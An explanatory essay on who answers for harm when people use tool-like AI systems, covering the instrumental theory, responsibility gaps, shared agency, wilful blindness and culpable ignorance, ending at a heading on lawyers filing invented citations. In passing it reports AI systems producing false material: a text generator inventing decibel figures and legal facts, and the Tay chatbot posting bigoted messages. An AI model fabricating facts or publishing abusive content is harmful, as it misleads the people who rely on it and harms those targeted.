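# Human responsibility for the misuse of tool-like AI, and what supervising such systems requires

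## Tool-like AI, misuse and the kinds of responsibility

Human responsibility for the misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns who must answer for harm that results when a person uses an AI system. The question looks simplest for systems that do nothing until a person gives them an instruction, such as a program that drafts letters or suggests a diagnosis to a doctor. Many people regard such a system as a tool and conclude that the user, the person who gives the instruction or acts on the output, is responsible. This conclusion draws on the instrumental theory, an older view of technology which holds that artefacts are neutral means to human ends. People dispute how widely this conclusion applies, because the user is rarely the only one involved. The maker is the company that designed and trained the system. Often there is also a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its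 own business, and it may have appointed a supervisor to check the outputs and step in when something goes wrong.

### What makes a system tool-like

A tool-like AI system follows a person's instructions and serves that person's purpose, and it does not choose or pursue goals of its own. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) argues that people should treat AI as an advanced instrument under human control, not as a competitor or collaborator. Her essay is about AI as a whole, but judging a particular case requires asking who sets the goal, who chooses the means, who decides when to act and who accepts the result.

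Suppose an office manager uses a text generator, a program that writes prose on request, to turn down a supplier's offer. She tells it what to refuse and why, reads the draft, strikes out a sentence and sends the letter. The program supplied most of the words, so the means were only partly her choice, but she chose the goal and the timing and approved the letter before sending it. A month later she connects the same program to the firm's mailbox, asks it to deal with suppliers and lets it send messages itself. She still sets the goal, but the software now determines which messages get an answer, what the answers say and when they go out. The supplier reads each answer before she does, if she reads it at all. She has changed only the program's permissions, not its model, the trained software that generates the text.

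"Tool" therefore describes how a system is set up, and one model can be set up in several ways at once. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It grades autonomy by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. On this scale, a program that can only do arithmetic but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has more autonomy than a very capable system that must consult its user before every action. Tool-like AI belongs at the operator end, where the user does the planning and the software acts only when the user asks or approves. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives the example of a grammar checker that suggests corrections as a person types but changes nothing without approval.

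A product's name is a poor guide to whether an AI system is working as a tool or as an agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) distinguishes generative AI, which can tell a traveller the best train from Paris to London, from AI agents, which also book the ticket. This illustrates the two arrangements well, though a single model can do either. The word "agent" is not much help either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no accepted definition, and people apply the label both to software that merely calls another program and to software that independently pursues an objective through many steps. Users also change the arrangement themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of its programming assistant, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among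 people with about 750 sessions.

The argument that responsibility rests with the user concerns the first way of deploying AI, in which a person directs the system and accepts what it produces. In 2026, however, people often deploy AI in the second, more autonomous way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that since August, new sessions on several subscription plans have started with an automated check instead of requiring the person to approve each action.

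### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers measure a machine's autonomy by how far it can run without intervention, while philosophers use the word for the capacity to weigh considerations, decide based on them and answer for the decision. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, calls these the negative and positive senses of autonomy and holds that only the positive sense is relevant to moral responsibility.

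Engineering autonomy and moral autonomy can each exist without much of the other. A program that answers mail all night has considerable engineering autonomy but, as far as anyone has shown, no moral autonomy. A trainee whose boss reads every letter has little engineering autonomy, yet she can still answer for what she writes. Suppose the program sends a supplier something insulting. An engineer may be able to explain the message by tracing the inputs and settings that produced it, but that explanation doesn't justify sending it. The handbook chapter adds that blaming a machine has a point only if the machine can feel the blame in some way, which present systems cannot. It leaves open whether later machines might, but says that this still wouldn't make them morally responsible, since a dog can feel pain and nobody holds it morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

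Giving software more freedom to act changes how much control the people around it have, but it does not make the software a party that could take the blame in their place.

### Deliberate misuse, careless reliance and malfunction

Deliberate misuse is using a system to do something the user knows to be wrong or harmful, as when a fraudster has the text generator write letters in a bank's name. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the danger in such cases to human intent, since the system may work exactly as its designers meant it to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines misuse more narrowly as instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. This definition suits a developer deciding which requests to block, but it leaves out the user who does harm with a system built for harm. *A Different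 Approach to AI Safety* (2025) likens such a system to a weapon and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which a person can use to attack somebody or simply handle carelessly.

Careless reliance is acting on an output without the checking the situation calls for. For example, a paralegal might ask the generator how much notice a lease requires, be told "one month", and pass that on to the tenant without opening the lease, which requires three. The paralegal meant no harm. How much checking is due depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, so the same trust in a draft birthday greeting would be harmless.

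In a plain malfunction, the system departs from its maker's specification in a way the user had no reason to expect. Matthias illustrated the difference with a candle in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an essay on machines that learn. If a man burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way, he is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one who knows how to use a candle would expect it to explode. An equivalent for the text generator would be a fault that sends an approved letter to the wrong address.

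Careless reliance is harder to tell apart from malfunction than the candle example suggests, because the distinction depends partly on what the maker tells users about the product. If the maker warned that the program often gets facts wrong, a false notice period is normal behaviour and the paralegal should have checked it. If the maker sold the program as a dependable legal reference, the same error looks much more like a defect. Shah and colleagues' category of "mistakes" covers harm that a system causes without anyone intending it, and could include both versions of the lease story. That category works for engineers, who can reduce both kinds of error by testing, but it is too broad for assigning blame, since the paralegal was careless in the first version, while perhaps only the maker was in the second.

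### What "responsible" can mean

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes three meanings of "responsibility" with the story of a scientist handling a tube of lethal toxin. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and several colleagues die. She is causally responsible because her actions were part of the chain of events that led to the deaths. If she had dropped the tube on purpose to kill them, she would also be morally responsible, meaning that she would be a fitting target of blame, or of praise if the outcome were good. Moral responsibility does not require punishment, and some wrongs are too slight to punish. Whether or not an accident happens, the scientist also has a duty to make sure that the room is sealed and the tubes have no cracks. The chapter calls this role responsibility, which concerns harm that someone can still prevent.

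Responsibility can also mean accountability or liability. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, as the scientist might have to do before a safety board. Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm. It can exist without moral blame, so a laboratory might owe money to the bereaved families even if everyone in it had behaved well.

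Some of these kinds of responsibility depend on others. Moral responsibility requires causal involvement, in a broad sense that includes merely giving the order. Someone who neglects a duty that comes with their role can be blamed for neglecting it. But the claim "the user is responsible for the output" can mean that the user caused the harm, deserves blame for it, must explain it, must pay for it or ought to have prevented it, and a good argument for one of these may not support another.

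### The conditions of moral responsibility

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for a harm only if she contributed to it causally, knew enough about what she was doing, and controlled her own conduct, meaning that she could weigh the alternatives and act on her decision. The fraudster clearly meets all three conditions. The paralegal plainly contributed to the tenant's trouble and acted freely, but may not have known enough, because the paralegal believed the answer.

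However, ignorance does not always excuse people from responsibility. The handbook chapter gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and causes an accident, unaware that the law forbids it. She is still responsible, because anyone who drives ought to know that rule. Careless reliance on AI is similar. The paralegal did not know that the answer was false, but could have read the lease, and reading it was part of the job. This reasoning does not support blaming a user who could not have found the error with reasonable effort.

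Control over one's own conduct is also a weaker requirement than control over everything that follows from it. A person with epilepsy who decides to drive, knowing the risk, may have a seizure at the wheel and injure a cyclist. The driver controls nothing at the moment of the collision, but the chapter still treats the driver as a candidate for blame because they freely decided to drive and knew what might happen.

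### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, so even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. This differs from a case in which several people are responsible and their shares are hard to determine. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 and nearly 200 people died, one man had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. People were to blame, although it was hard to say how much responsibility each of them bore.

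Matthias, who introduced the term "responsibility gap", thought that machines that learn would create such gaps, and he began his argument with machines that do not learn. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual, written or implicit, that specifies how the machine will respond to different inputs. The manual in effect transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who then switches the machine on accepts responsibility for what it does within those specifications, and the manufacturer is responsible when it departs from them. Sometimes nobody is responsible. For example, if a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, society accepts the loss as an accident. Ordinary machines therefore create no responsibility gap, because either somebody has enough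 control over them to answer for what they do, or the harm is a misfortune for which nobody is at fault.

Learning machines upset this division. Matthias describes a lift system in an office tower that adjusts to traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own settings since delivery, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. A proof that waiting times will approach the best possible average does not help the executive, because such a system learns by making errors along the way.

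Matthias links the loss of control to changes in programming. A programmer who writes every statement can inspect and correct each one. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples and stores it as numerical weights, so the programmer can only test how it responds. If the system keeps learning in use, the test results go out of date. Matthias concludes that no person has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be blamed fairly for them. Society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

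The handbook chapter replies to Matthias with the example of an epileptic driver. If people can be responsible for risks they knowingly take, even after they have lost control, then a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can be responsible for the civilians it kills, because that kind of harm was foreseeable even if the particular deaths were not. This narrows the responsibility gap, but the chapter concedes that one may remain where nobody foresaw the consequences or should have foreseen them. Matthias's lift is closer to that case than a weapon is.

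The office manager's drafting program resembles both of Matthias's kinds of machine, because it runs on a neural network and no manual lists the sentences it will produce. But the supplier receives only what the manager chooses to send. Matthias considered a similar safeguard in a footnote about a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he set the idea aside because the program was meant for places that have no such expert. Where a competent person does check the result, his argument doesn't apply, because it depends on nobody having sufficient control. But he also held that supervision becomes impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow. A user in that position who approves an output has no more control over it than the man whose candle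 explodes has over the explosion.

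## The argument that responsibility rests with the user

When the office manager sends the letter that her program drafted, the supplier will say that she turned the offer down, not that the program did. The argument for holding users responsible generalises from cases like this:

1. Only a being that can grasp reasons and answer for its conduct can be morally responsible for a harm.
2. A tool-like AI system is not such a being.
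3. A person used the system as a means to an end, and the harm resulted from that use.
4. Someone who brings something about by means of a tool has done it themselves.
5. Therefore, the user is responsible for the harm.

Much of this argument comes from the instrumental theory of technology. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, reduced the theory to two statements, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. The two are connected because people set ends and find the means to reach them. Andrew Feenberg, a later philosopher of technology, calls the theory the most widely accepted view of technology and summarises it as the idea that technologies are tools ready to serve their users' purposes. Both men described the theory but thought it inadequate.

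The conclusion still allows a user such as the paralegal to be excused, because blame depends on the user's knowledge and control.

### Why the system cannot be responsible

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of computing, argues in *Computer systems* (2006) that software cannot answer for what it does. She takes five conditions for action from the philosophical literature. An agent must have certain mental states, including an intention to act. It must behave outwardly, its internal states must cause that behaviour, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone whom it can harm or help. A computer that switches off a life-support machine meets the last four but fails the first because it has no mental states. Even if people called its internal states "mental", Johnson argues, it would still lack an intention to act that arises from freedom.

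She illustrates the point with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something terrible, and both see a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. The difference is that John formed an intention to act, which he was free not to form.

Some people reply that learning systems are not fully deterministic either, so they might be free in a similar way. Johnson answers that nobody can know whether the unpredictability of a computer resembles human freedom in the respect that matters, and she admits that human freedom is itself somewhat mysterious. Her answer doesn't fully support her conclusion, because it shows only that no one has established that computers are free, not that they never could be. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* makes the stronger claim that robots, as products of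 engineering, cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. If that is right, neither present nor future robots can be morally responsible. The argument about users doesn't depend on this stronger claim, since it concerns only the systems that people direct today.

Answering for one's conduct also takes more than giving an explanation. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, observed in *Mind the Gap* (2017) that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, could not explain its moves, so its programmers and the commentators had to. Text generators, by contrast, will explain or apologise for anything on request. But if the office manager asks her program why the letter was so rude, and then asks it to argue that the letter was not rude, she will probably get two fluent answers, neither of which commits the program to anything.

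### Acting by means of a tool

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson defends the claim that someone who uses a tool to do something has done it themselves. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she uses "slave" to mean a servant that somebody owns, and thinks that owning a servant is acceptable only if the servant is not a person. People determine a robot's goals, either directly or by deciding how it will acquire them. If a robot's only goals come from its user, she argues, it is reasonable to regard it as an extension of that user. The operator is ordinarily at fault for damage done with it, and gets the credit for any benefit. Johnson similarly compares an artefact in use to a prosthesis.

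Bryson applies this argument to weapons too. Nobody expects a dishwasher or a cash machine to be a moral agent, and she sees no technological reason to expect a mobile gun to be one. The gun is more dangerous than a dishwasher, but that doesn't make it any more capable of being responsible for what it does.

In *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), Holtgrave defends the tool view in the context of art. Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints to order. The pictures come out wrong at first, but the painter gradually learns which orders produce which results and ends up using the robot much like a brush. A visitor without this knowledge insists that the robot made the picture. Holtgrave concludes that people tend to see a second agent at work when they don't know how to use a device, just as someone might blame a toaster for burning their hair. Randomness doesn't change who made the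 picture, because an artist who decides to throw dice is still the author of whatever comes up.

Holtgrave's argument is about credit for a picture, and it doesn't apply as easily to blame for harm. If a result belongs to the user because they have mastered the tool, then it belongs less fully to a novice. A user of a text generator may know how to get a polite letter from it without knowing which requests will produce an invented fact. Holtgrave would say that this user is not handling the tool properly. But he also mentions that a toaster may be broken, in which case the user hasn't mishandled it.

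The claim that people are the ones who act when they use tools is therefore most convincing when they get the result they wanted. A fraudster who asks an AI for a letter in a bank's name and posts it has deceived the recipient, just as he would have with a typewriter. But if the head flies off a carpenter's hammer and hits a passer-by, few people would say that the carpenter struck the passer-by, even though he was using the hammer. They would ask whether he knew the head was loose and who made the hammer.

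### Whether people use an AI system or work with it

Some philosophers reject the premise that people merely use advanced systems, and hold that people and machines act together. Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), argues that automated cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated but not independent agency. In his account, such a machine has supervised agency, meaning that it pursues a goal by representing its surroundings and following certain rules, while someone with authority over it can stop it or take control. Nyholm regards this as a form of collaboration between person and machine, so he uses theories about what people do together to identify who is responsible.

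He compares a person supervising a car on autopilot with an adult who robs a bank together with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the robbery was the adult's idea and the adult would step in with orders if necessary. In the same way, the person supervising the car is responsible even though the car does the driving. If the manufacturer instead monitors the car and keeps updating its software to match the manufacturer's view of how it should drive, the people at the manufacturer are responsible.

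In *Instrumental Robots* (2020), the philosopher Sebastian Köhler accepts most of this. He agrees about who is responsible in each case and that the car is an agent. On the theory of agency he assumes, an agent needs only states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act when the two differ. A Go program plausibly has all of these, since it represents the position on the board, has winning as its goal, and selects moves accordingly. Köhler calls such systems minimal agents, a category that also includes animals and children, and distinguishes them from moral agents, who can be responsible for what they do.

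He disagrees with Nyholm about the word "together". Two people who go for a walk together are doing something different from two strangers who happen to be walking side by side. Philosophers of action generally explain the difference by saying that the first pair share an intention, but they disagree about what sharing an intention involves. For Margaret Gilbert, it involves obligations to each other, and only moral agents can have obligations. John Searle treats shared intentions as a basic biological phenomenon, which excludes computers from the start. Köhler therefore tests Nyholm's proposal against the theory most favourable to it, Michael Bratman's. According to Bratman, Anna and Ben share an intention to drive home if they meet three conditions:

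- Anna intends that they drive home, and so does Ben.
- Each intends that they do so because of both these intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

A passenger and a car on autopilot need not meet even the first condition. The passenger may intend to use the car to get home, while the car's goal is only to reach an address. The car can do its job without any intention about what the two of them will do. Köhler argues that this is still a problem if the passenger is more like a boss than an equal partner. Authority changes only how the plans come to fit together, because the subordinate adopts the boss's orders instead of negotiating. A boss and a subordinate still need a shared intention.

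Köhler's own explanation is that the passenger uses the car as an instrument. People already use minimal agents this way when they ride horses or keep cats to catch mice, and they do so under established norms about who answers for the results. Someone who trains attack dogs for the police must train them well enough for the work, make sure handlers can control them and warn the handlers about the risks. The handler must understand those risks, protect bystanders and never set the dog on innocent people. Köhler thinks that similar but stricter norms apply to people who design and use AI, because they have more control over it than anyone has over a dog. It makes no moral difference whether the instrument is an agent. If a dog and a machine with a random element each have a five percent chance of injuring a bystander, using the dog is no better or worse than using the machine. He even explains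 the bank robbery this way, since the adult uses the child as an instrument.

This lets Köhler answer those who think that unpredictable machines leave nobody responsible. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess engine, but the moves can't hurt anyone. Sending an armed robot into battle with no idea how it will behave is reckless, and whoever sent it is to blame because it was unpredictable. More often, designers and users know roughly what a system will do but can't rule out a harmful failure. The same is true of a well-trained dog, and people who knowingly take such risks often have to answer for them. If the risk was low enough and everyone took due care, Köhler considers the harm an accident, which leaves no responsibility gap because nobody ought to have been responsible.

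Köhler's case against collaboration is persuasive, and it is even stronger for tool-like AI than for cars. A program that drafts a letter on request doesn't need any intention about what it and the office manager will do together. Margaryan also rejects talk of collaboration, arguing that collaborators need comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility. Köhler's treatment of accidents is less convincing. Whether the executive in Matthias's office tower was the victim of an accident depends on whether somebody ought to answer for a lift that learns by making mistakes, and the comparison with dogs doesn't settle that.

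Nyholm and Köhler disagree less than they appear to. To find the responsible person, Nyholm asks who is supervising the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands how it works. Köhler points out that people would ask the same questions about any instrument. For the office manager's letter, the answers point to both the manager and the program's maker. She can start and stop the program and she sees the draft, but the maker understands the program far better and determined much of how it writes.

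### Systems that take a worker's place

Gunkel doubts the tool view for a different reason, which is that some technologies are no longer tools. He thinks this limits the instrumental theory but does not make it simply false. He borrows Karl Marx's distinction between a tool, which a worker uses, and a machine, which takes the worker's place. A self-driving car is still a car, but it replaces the driver. In February 2016 the US road safety agency told Google that it would interpret "driver" as the company's driving system, not as anyone sitting in the car.

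Gunkel's other examples include Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from conversations on social media and released in March 2016. It soon began posting bigoted messages. Microsoft first blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Two days after the release it apologised, but Gunkel reads the apology as taking responsibility only for failing to anticipate the abuse, not for the messages. He accepts that Tay was not a moral agent but treats it as an example of Matthias's responsibility gap, because the engineers had deliberately built something whose behaviour they could not foresee.

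Neither the car nor Tay is tool-like in the sense that matters here, because the car steers without waiting for approval and Tay published its own messages. But the office manager's drafting program arguably does replace a worker, the secretary who might once have written the letter. The manager is still responsible, as she would have been for a letter that her secretary wrote and she signed, but one fewer person can notice a mistake. A good secretary would have checked the figures and could have been at fault for getting them wrong. With the program, nobody has the duty to check them unless the manager takes it on.

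Gunkel considers two alternatives to treating everything as a tool. One is to build machines that follow moral rules and treat them as responsible in a limited sense, much as the law treats companies as persons. The other is to spread responsibility across a network of people and machines. Kropp and Renner similarly see agency in automated healthcare as emerging from the interactions of staff, patients, instruments and software. They observe that robots depend on people to deploy and maintain them, and that this work in turn depends on the robots and the surrounding infrastructure.

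That is a good description of how a hospital works, but it doesn't identify who has to answer to an injured patient. Gunkel himself notes that someone must still decide who bears which part of the responsibility, and that people in a network can exploit the uncertainty. At the Nuremberg trials, minor officials blamed their superiors by saying that they had followed orders. After the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, senior figures blamed a "few bad apples" among the soldiers. Bryson uses the Abu Ghraib case to argue against blaming robots. She says that ultimate responsibility lies with the chain of command that created the environment in which the soldiers worked.

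### From "a human" to "the user alone"

If the premises are true, they establish that the user is a candidate for responsibility, but not that the user is the only one. That stronger conclusion needs the further premise that no other person's contribution to the harm counts. The original premises exclude only the software from blame. The maker also used the system as a means to an end when it sold it, and so did the deployer who bought it to save on staff.

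The leading defenders of the tool view reject this further premise. Bryson says the manufacturer may be at fault if a system malfunctions because it was badly made. She also writes that "we design, manufacture, own and operate robots" and that they are entirely our responsibility. Her "we" covers several groups, since the people who design a robot rarely operate it. Johnson explicitly wants moral evaluation to cover the designer, the artefact and the user. Köhler gives duties to the dog trainer as well as the handler.

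Some people blame the user because they see AI as a tool, but much the same premises can lead to an emphasis on the maker. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr argues that AI is a tool built by people with clear interests, often corporate ones, and that humanising it helps its creators avoid responsibility.

Deployers can benefit from the confusion too. Bryson describes an unstaffed railway station early on a Sunday morning. The ticket machine may work in more languages than a clerk at a small station could speak, but when a train fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise or to order a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. She argues that such automation saves on wages and also lowers the standard of service the company is responsible for, from what a person could reasonably do to what the machine can do. The passenger was the ticket machine's user, but it would be absurd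 to hold them responsible for the missing taxi.

People may hold the user responsible partly because the user is easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as tasks spread across more people and technologies. The office manager's name is at the bottom of the letter, but she and the supplier probably don't know who trained the model. This gives the supplier a practical reason to complain to her first, but it doesn't show that she alone is responsible.

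Holding the maker responsible doesn't reduce the user's responsibility, because there isn't a fixed amount to divide between them. If two people plan a burglary and one of them only drives the car, the driver's guilt doesn't make the other less guilty. Similarly, someone can hold the fraudster fully responsible for his letters and still ask whether the company that supplied the program behaved badly.

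A defender of the further premise could argue that a person who freely decides to do wrong takes over the responsibility from everyone who merely supplied the means. This is plausible for a shop that sold a hammer to an ordinary-looking customer who later attacked somebody with it, but much less plausible if the customer had announced his plans at the till. The argument also hardly applies to careless reliance, because the paralegal never decided to do anything wrong. It is a claim about how one person's choice affects another's responsibility, so its defenders would need to justify it whether or not the thing supplied was a tool.

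### Whether tools are morally neutral

Another way to defend the further premise is to say that tools are morally neutral. If a tool is neither good nor bad in itself, whatever makes its use good or bad must come from the user. The best-known version is the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended it in a 2014 essay, arguing that artefacts do not contain values. On his view, values are things that people hold and act on, and examining a gun reveals metal parts but no values. Besides, so many people with different aims contribute to making an artefact that it would be hard to say whose values it contained.

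Langdon Winner had argued the opposite in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. According to Winner, the New York planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses to pass, which kept poor and Black people, who relied on buses, away from his parks and beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed this account, partly because the law already barred buses from the parkways. Even if Joerges is right about Moses, a low bridge keeps out tall vehicles whatever their drivers want.

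Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, applied a similar thought to guns. An angry man who means only to hurt someone may kill them because he has a gun in his hand. Latour concluded that neither the gun nor the man does the killing alone, because each changes when they come together. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek likewise argues that ethics should be about associations of people and technologies. He thinks it is equally inadequate to call ethics purely human and to call technologies human agents.

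Johnson gives a more modest account of what artefacts contribute. Suppose soldiers lay a landmine during a battle and a child steps on it many years later. Neither the soldiers nor the designers meant to kill that child, but the designers made a device that explodes under anyone's weight, and the soldiers chose where to put it. Together these decisions explain the child's death. Johnson says that artefacts have "intentionality", meaning that their designers have set them up to respond in particular ways and that they stay that way after the designers have gone. She concludes that landmines are "far from neutral", although they are not moral agents. Brey (2014) takes a similar middle position and calls artefacts "moral factors", components of a larger arrangement that have moral implications but no moral agency.

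A defender of neutrality can accept everything in these examples. Pitt replies to the story of the bridges that a plan of one would show only its dimensions, and that any prejudice was Moses's. A defender could also say that the landmine is terrible because of what its designers and the soldiers decided to do, and that the metal and explosive have no values of their own. Similarly, the gun gave Latour's angry man a new option, but on this view he was the one who took it.

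This reply seems right that values belong to people rather than artefacts, but it doesn't help to show that the user alone is responsible. If the values behind a landmine belong to people, those people include its designers and everyone else whose decisions shaped it, so the moral question extends to them too. Winner and Johnson connect makers to that question more directly, by looking at what their designs do. Both sides can agree that the designer of an artefact is sometimes to blame, though the artefact never is.

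A weaker kind of neutrality matters more for AI. Some artefacts have so many uses, most of them harmless, that supplying them reveals little about anyone's intentions. A hammer is neutral in this sense, unlike a landmine, and a text generator is closer to the hammer. Johnson accepts that computers can do a very wide range of things, but adds that computer systems make some actions easier and therefore more likely. Even a general-purpose program could have such effects, and experiments can measure their size.

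People can regard AI as a tool without believing that it is neutral. Margaryan, for example, warns that people may become dependent on the logic their tools encode, which could reduce their autonomy. Suppose the office manager's program puts a large "send" button under every draft and hides the supplier's original message. The program is still a tool, and she still sends the letter. But whoever designed the screen has made her more likely to send a letter containing a mistake.

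## When a user is to blame and when a user is excused

An office manager who sends a supplier a false statement written by her drafting program may know it is false, suspect it, or have no idea. The user of a tool-like system has nearly always helped cause the result and was usually free to act differently, so most disputes about blame concern what she knew and what she should have found out.

### Deliberate misuse

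A fraudster who writes in a bank's name means to deceive, and he is to blame even if a program chose every word, just as he would be if he had hired a human letter-writer. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), a judgment of the High Court in London, mentions a case unrelated to AI in which an English barrister went to prison for 12 months for deliberately causing another person to put an invented precedent before a court. Using an intermediary did not reduce the barrister's guilt, and a program is a weaker excuse than a human intermediary because a human makes a moral choice of their own.

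If the fraudster orders five hundred letters and reads only ten, he is still to blame for the lies in the other 490, because he wanted lies of that kind. His blame is less clear if the program does something different in kind, such as adding a threat of violence to a letter he wanted to sound friendly. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines an automated car factory that runs whenever a person presses a button. If the factory builds the car as planned, that person is responsible for it. But if the robots find a part missing and improvise a substitute, Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person fully responsible for a result they could neither foresee nor control. The fraudster has less claim to this excuse than the person who pressed the button, since he had no legitimate reason to run the program. Even so, how much he is to blame for the threat depends on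 whether he should have expected something like it.

### Leaving the improper means unstated

Suppose a marketing manager asks a text generator for figures proving that his company's vacuum cleaner is the quietest on the market. As far as he knows, nobody has measured the noise. The program returns a table of decibel readings. He suspects it made them up, but he doesn't ask where they came from, because he would probably have to drop the advertisement if he found out. He never told the program to invent anything, and he can truthfully say he didn't know it had.

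Lawyers call this wilful blindness or conscious avoidance. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court set two requirements for it. A person must believe it highly probable that some fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents the fryer might infringe, without telling him about the copying. The lawyer found no problem, but the Court held that a jury could treat the company as having known about the rival's patent.

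The marketing manager did less than that company, since he only failed to ask a question. Morally this makes little difference, because he kept himself ignorant so that he could carry on. A strong suspicion gives him nearly as much reason to stop as certainty would. If his suspicion is faint, it is reasonable to object that he is reckless but no worse, since he is aware of a risk and suspecting something isn't the same as knowing it.

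Giving a program an open-ended instruction is not enough to make a user wilfully blind. The office manager who asks for "a firmer letter" leaves most of the means to the program, but she has no particular reason to expect lies. The marketing manager avoided checking the figures because they seemed wrong, unlike the paralegal, who repeated a program's false answer about a lease without checking it because it seemed right.

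### Tracing ignorance to an earlier failure

The paralegal did not know or suspect that the lease required three months' notice instead of one. Philosophers who still blame someone in this position usually trace the ignorance to an earlier failure. Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he has not read the journal that would have warned him. She calls his failure to read the journal a "benighting act", meaning one that leaves the person ignorant, and his giving too much oxygen an unwitting wrongful act.

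The paralegal's benighting act was leaving the lease unopened, and the unwitting wrongful act was giving the tenant the wrong notice period. The argument works only if the paralegal is to blame for not opening the lease, could have foreseen that this might mislead the tenant, and could have learned the truth by opening it. If the paralegal's copy had a misprint and also gave one month, the paralegal would still have been careless, but the carelessness would not explain the ignorance, because reading the lease would not have corrected it.

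Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), accepts tracing but thinks it leads much further back than people suppose. If the paralegal left the lease unopened because nobody had explained that text generators invent facts, then the failure to check was itself due to ignorance, and we have to look for blame in something earlier, such as a skipped training session. Rosen thinks this search can end only at a moment when the person knew what they ought to do and did something else. He argues that we can hardly ever identify such a moment with confidence, so we should rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

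Many philosophers reply that a fair opportunity to know better is enough for blame. This disagreement often matters less with text generators, because many users have been warned. A lawyer who has read her regulator's guidance on invented cases, but files an unchecked list of cases because she is late, may be close to Rosen's clear-eyed wrongdoer.

Manuel Vargas raised a different problem in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005): people often can't foresee where an earlier choice will lead. A fourteen-year-old who gets used to copying answers from a program can hardly foresee that she will approve a wrong dose as a nurse at thirty. This is a good objection to tracing blame back over many years, but most careless reliance can be traced to a much more recent choice. The paralegal may have skipped reading the lease and misled the tenant within the same hour, and the tenant's loss was exactly the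 kind of harm that reading a lease prevents.

George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), doubts that blame requires tracing. People will blame someone who forgets a dog in a hot car even if that person made no earlier bad decision. Sher's explanation is that the lapse falls below the standard that applies to the person and arises from the traits and attitudes that make them who they are. His account covers more users than tracing does. It could include people who never decided to skip a check but slipped into accepting whatever the machine produced, a tendency called automation bias. It is also harsher, because it allows blame for people who made no bad choice, which they may find unfair.

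### How much checking a user owes

A rough guide to when checking is due comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is due when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose reading the lease takes £10 of the paralegal's time, the program gets one such question in ten wrong, and a wrong answer would cost the tenant £2,000. The expected loss is £200, so the paralegal should read the lease. Even if reading it revealed only half of the errors, it would save £100 on average.

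Users may underestimate P, especially with specialist products. According to an article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), legal research systems that retrieve documents before answering still "hallucinate", or produce false material, 17% to 33% of the time. The risk also grows with the number of answers. If a lawyer puts ten answers into a brief and each has an independent 17% chance of containing something false, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%.

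A user's profession can raise the standard for reasons that the formula leaves out. Judges and clients can't repeat all of a lawyer's research, so they depend on the lawyer to have done it properly. Users may also be biased when deciding whether to check, since they bear the burden of checking and the loss often falls on someone else.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

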